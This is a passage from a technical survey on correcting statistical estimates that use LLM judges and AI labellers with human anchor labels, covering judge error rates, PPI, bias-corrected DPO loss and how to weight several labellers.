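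As with Kohli's panel of nine, adding more judges helps little when they share mistakes. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, compared a panel of 32 models with the spread of human opinion on three sets of language questions. The panel's votes matched that spread about as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen human labels per question would. They estimate that even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 2.4 to 4.0 labels per question.

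### If the judge's error rates were known

All of these limits assume that the developer learns about the judge's errors only from the human labels. Suppose the developer already knew that the judge accepts exactly 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If it accepted 72% of a new model's answers, the model's accuracy would have to be

$$\frac{0.72-0.30}{0.90-0.30}=70\%,$$

and the developer would need no human labels at all. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, show that with known error rates, $n$ human labels and $N$ further judge scores are together worth $n+r^2N$ human labels. With $r=0.6$, 1,000 human labels and 10,000 judge scores would be worth 4,600 human labels, and more judge scores would keep raising the total. If the developer had to estimate the error rates from the same 1,000 labels, the total would be only about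 1,490.

However, the calculation is misleading if the error rates are wrong. If the developer believed that the judge accepts 25% of wrong answers when it actually accepts 30%, the same calculation would give 72.3%, and more judge scores would only make the developer more confident in that wrong figure. Estimating the rates from human labels and putting them into the formula avoids a lasting error but is imprecise. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that even PPI without a tuned weight is more precise than this approach in large samples. For yes-or-no scores, PPI with the best weight is as precise as any method of its kind can be.

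Shen and colleagues propose a compromise that bounds the error rates. They use the human labels to calculate a range for each rate that has a 75% probability of containing the true value. They then search for the model accuracy and the two error rates that best explain all the human labels and judge scores together, but only allow error rates within these ranges. The ranges get narrower as the number of human labels grows.

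The method assumes that scores are yes or no, and that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the human-labelled answers as on the rest. Its estimates have less random variation, but they have some bias if a range misses the true value. When a model rarely fails, nearly all its answers are good, so the most important rate to get right is how often the judge wrongly flags a good answer.

In tests on toxic comments and unsafe replies, the method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, roughly the same effect as adding 10% more human labels. Estimating separate error rates for different levels of judge confidence lowered it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when human labels were scarce. These gains are much smaller than those from known error rates, as expected when the ranges come from the same human labels as the estimate. The theory covers only fixed error rates,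 so the evidence for the ranges comes from experiments.

### Anchor labels for training

The factor-two theorem applies to measuring a model, not training one. It does not rule out a student outperforming its judge, or a judge's labels more than doubling the effective number of human labels in training. The policies that DeepMind trained with a weaker judge did surpass that judge in mathematics. The theorem limits how much such a judge could help to confirm this.

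Developers can still use the same kind of correction in training. Xia, Xia and colleagues warn in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) that mixing a few human preference labels into a large AI-labelled set does not generally remove the AI's bias. For example, if the AI labeller picks the longer of two equally good answers 70% of the time, while people have no preference, adding a few human labels would leave most of that bias in the data.

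Their method has the AI label the human-labelled pairs as well, and measures how much the DPO loss changes when its labels replace the human ones. It subtracts the average change from the loss on the AI-labelled pairs:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{AI labels}}-\big(\mathcal L_{\text{AI labels on human pairs}}-\mathcal L_{\text{human labels on human pairs}}\big).$$

In the example, this brings the preference for longer answers back from 70% to 50%. If the answers in the two sets come from different models, the method also reweights the human-labelled pairs to resemble the AI-labelled ones. In experiments on film-review sentiment, summaries and dialogue, students trained this way came close to students trained entirely on human labels. The method relies on the human labels being right, and the estimated correction will be noisy if there are few of them.

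Trusted labels are also necessary for deciding how much weight each of several AI labellers should get. Li and Cai show this with the two possible truths from their proof that unlabelled data cannot reveal whether training helped. In that example, each item has three independent features, $u$, $z$ and $v$, each equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability. Two labellers give the marks

$$g_1=2u+z+v,\qquad g_2=-2u+z-v.$$

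The student's inputs include $u$ and $z$ but not $v$, so it learns $2u+z$ from the first labeller and $-2u+z$ from the second. The true mark is either $\tfrac12u+v$ or $-\tfrac12u-v$. The items, the labellers' marks and the trained students are the same in both cases. The table shows the student's mean squared error for different mixtures of the two labellers.

| Weight on labeller 1 | Weight on labeller 2 | Error if the truth is $\tfrac12u+v$ | Error if the truth is $-\tfrac12u-v$ |
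|---|---|---|---|
| 5/8 | 3/8 | 2 | 3 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 3/8 | 5/8 | 3 | 2 |

The best weights in one case are the worst of the three in the other, and no amount of unlabelled data would help the developer choose. Equal weights are a safe compromise but never the best choice. One correct label would be enough to identify the right case here, because the two possible truths always have opposite signs.

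With more labellers and noisy anchor labels, the developer needs more of them. What matters is the number of unresolved directions, meaning independent ways in which the students trained on different labellers differ and for which the developer doesn't yet know which way the truth lies. If there are $d$ of these and the anchor labels are random, Li and Cai show that $n$ labels can bring the expected extra error from imperfect weights down to about

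$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance that remains in the labels. No method can do better than this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. With $\sigma^2=1$ and $d=2$, an extra error of 0.01 takes about 200 anchor labels. The size of the student's representation does not appear in the formula, and $d$ is at most the number of labellers minus one. It can be smaller if the developer knows exactly how each labeller was trained, but with language models as labellers that kind of knowledge is unlikely to be available.

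Combining AI labellers with anchor labels can also beat any method that uses the anchor labels alone. This happens when there are too few anchor labels to teach the student the task directly and the best mixture of labellers already captures most of the task. But random anchor labels can miss rare cases. If the labellers differ on a kind of prompt that appears once in 1,000, a random set of 500 anchor labels has a 61% chance of including no prompts of that kind.

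These results, like Li and Cai's others, assume squared error and a linear student. Fine-tuning a whole language model breaks the linear assumption, so a developer should not use the formula to set a labelling budget.
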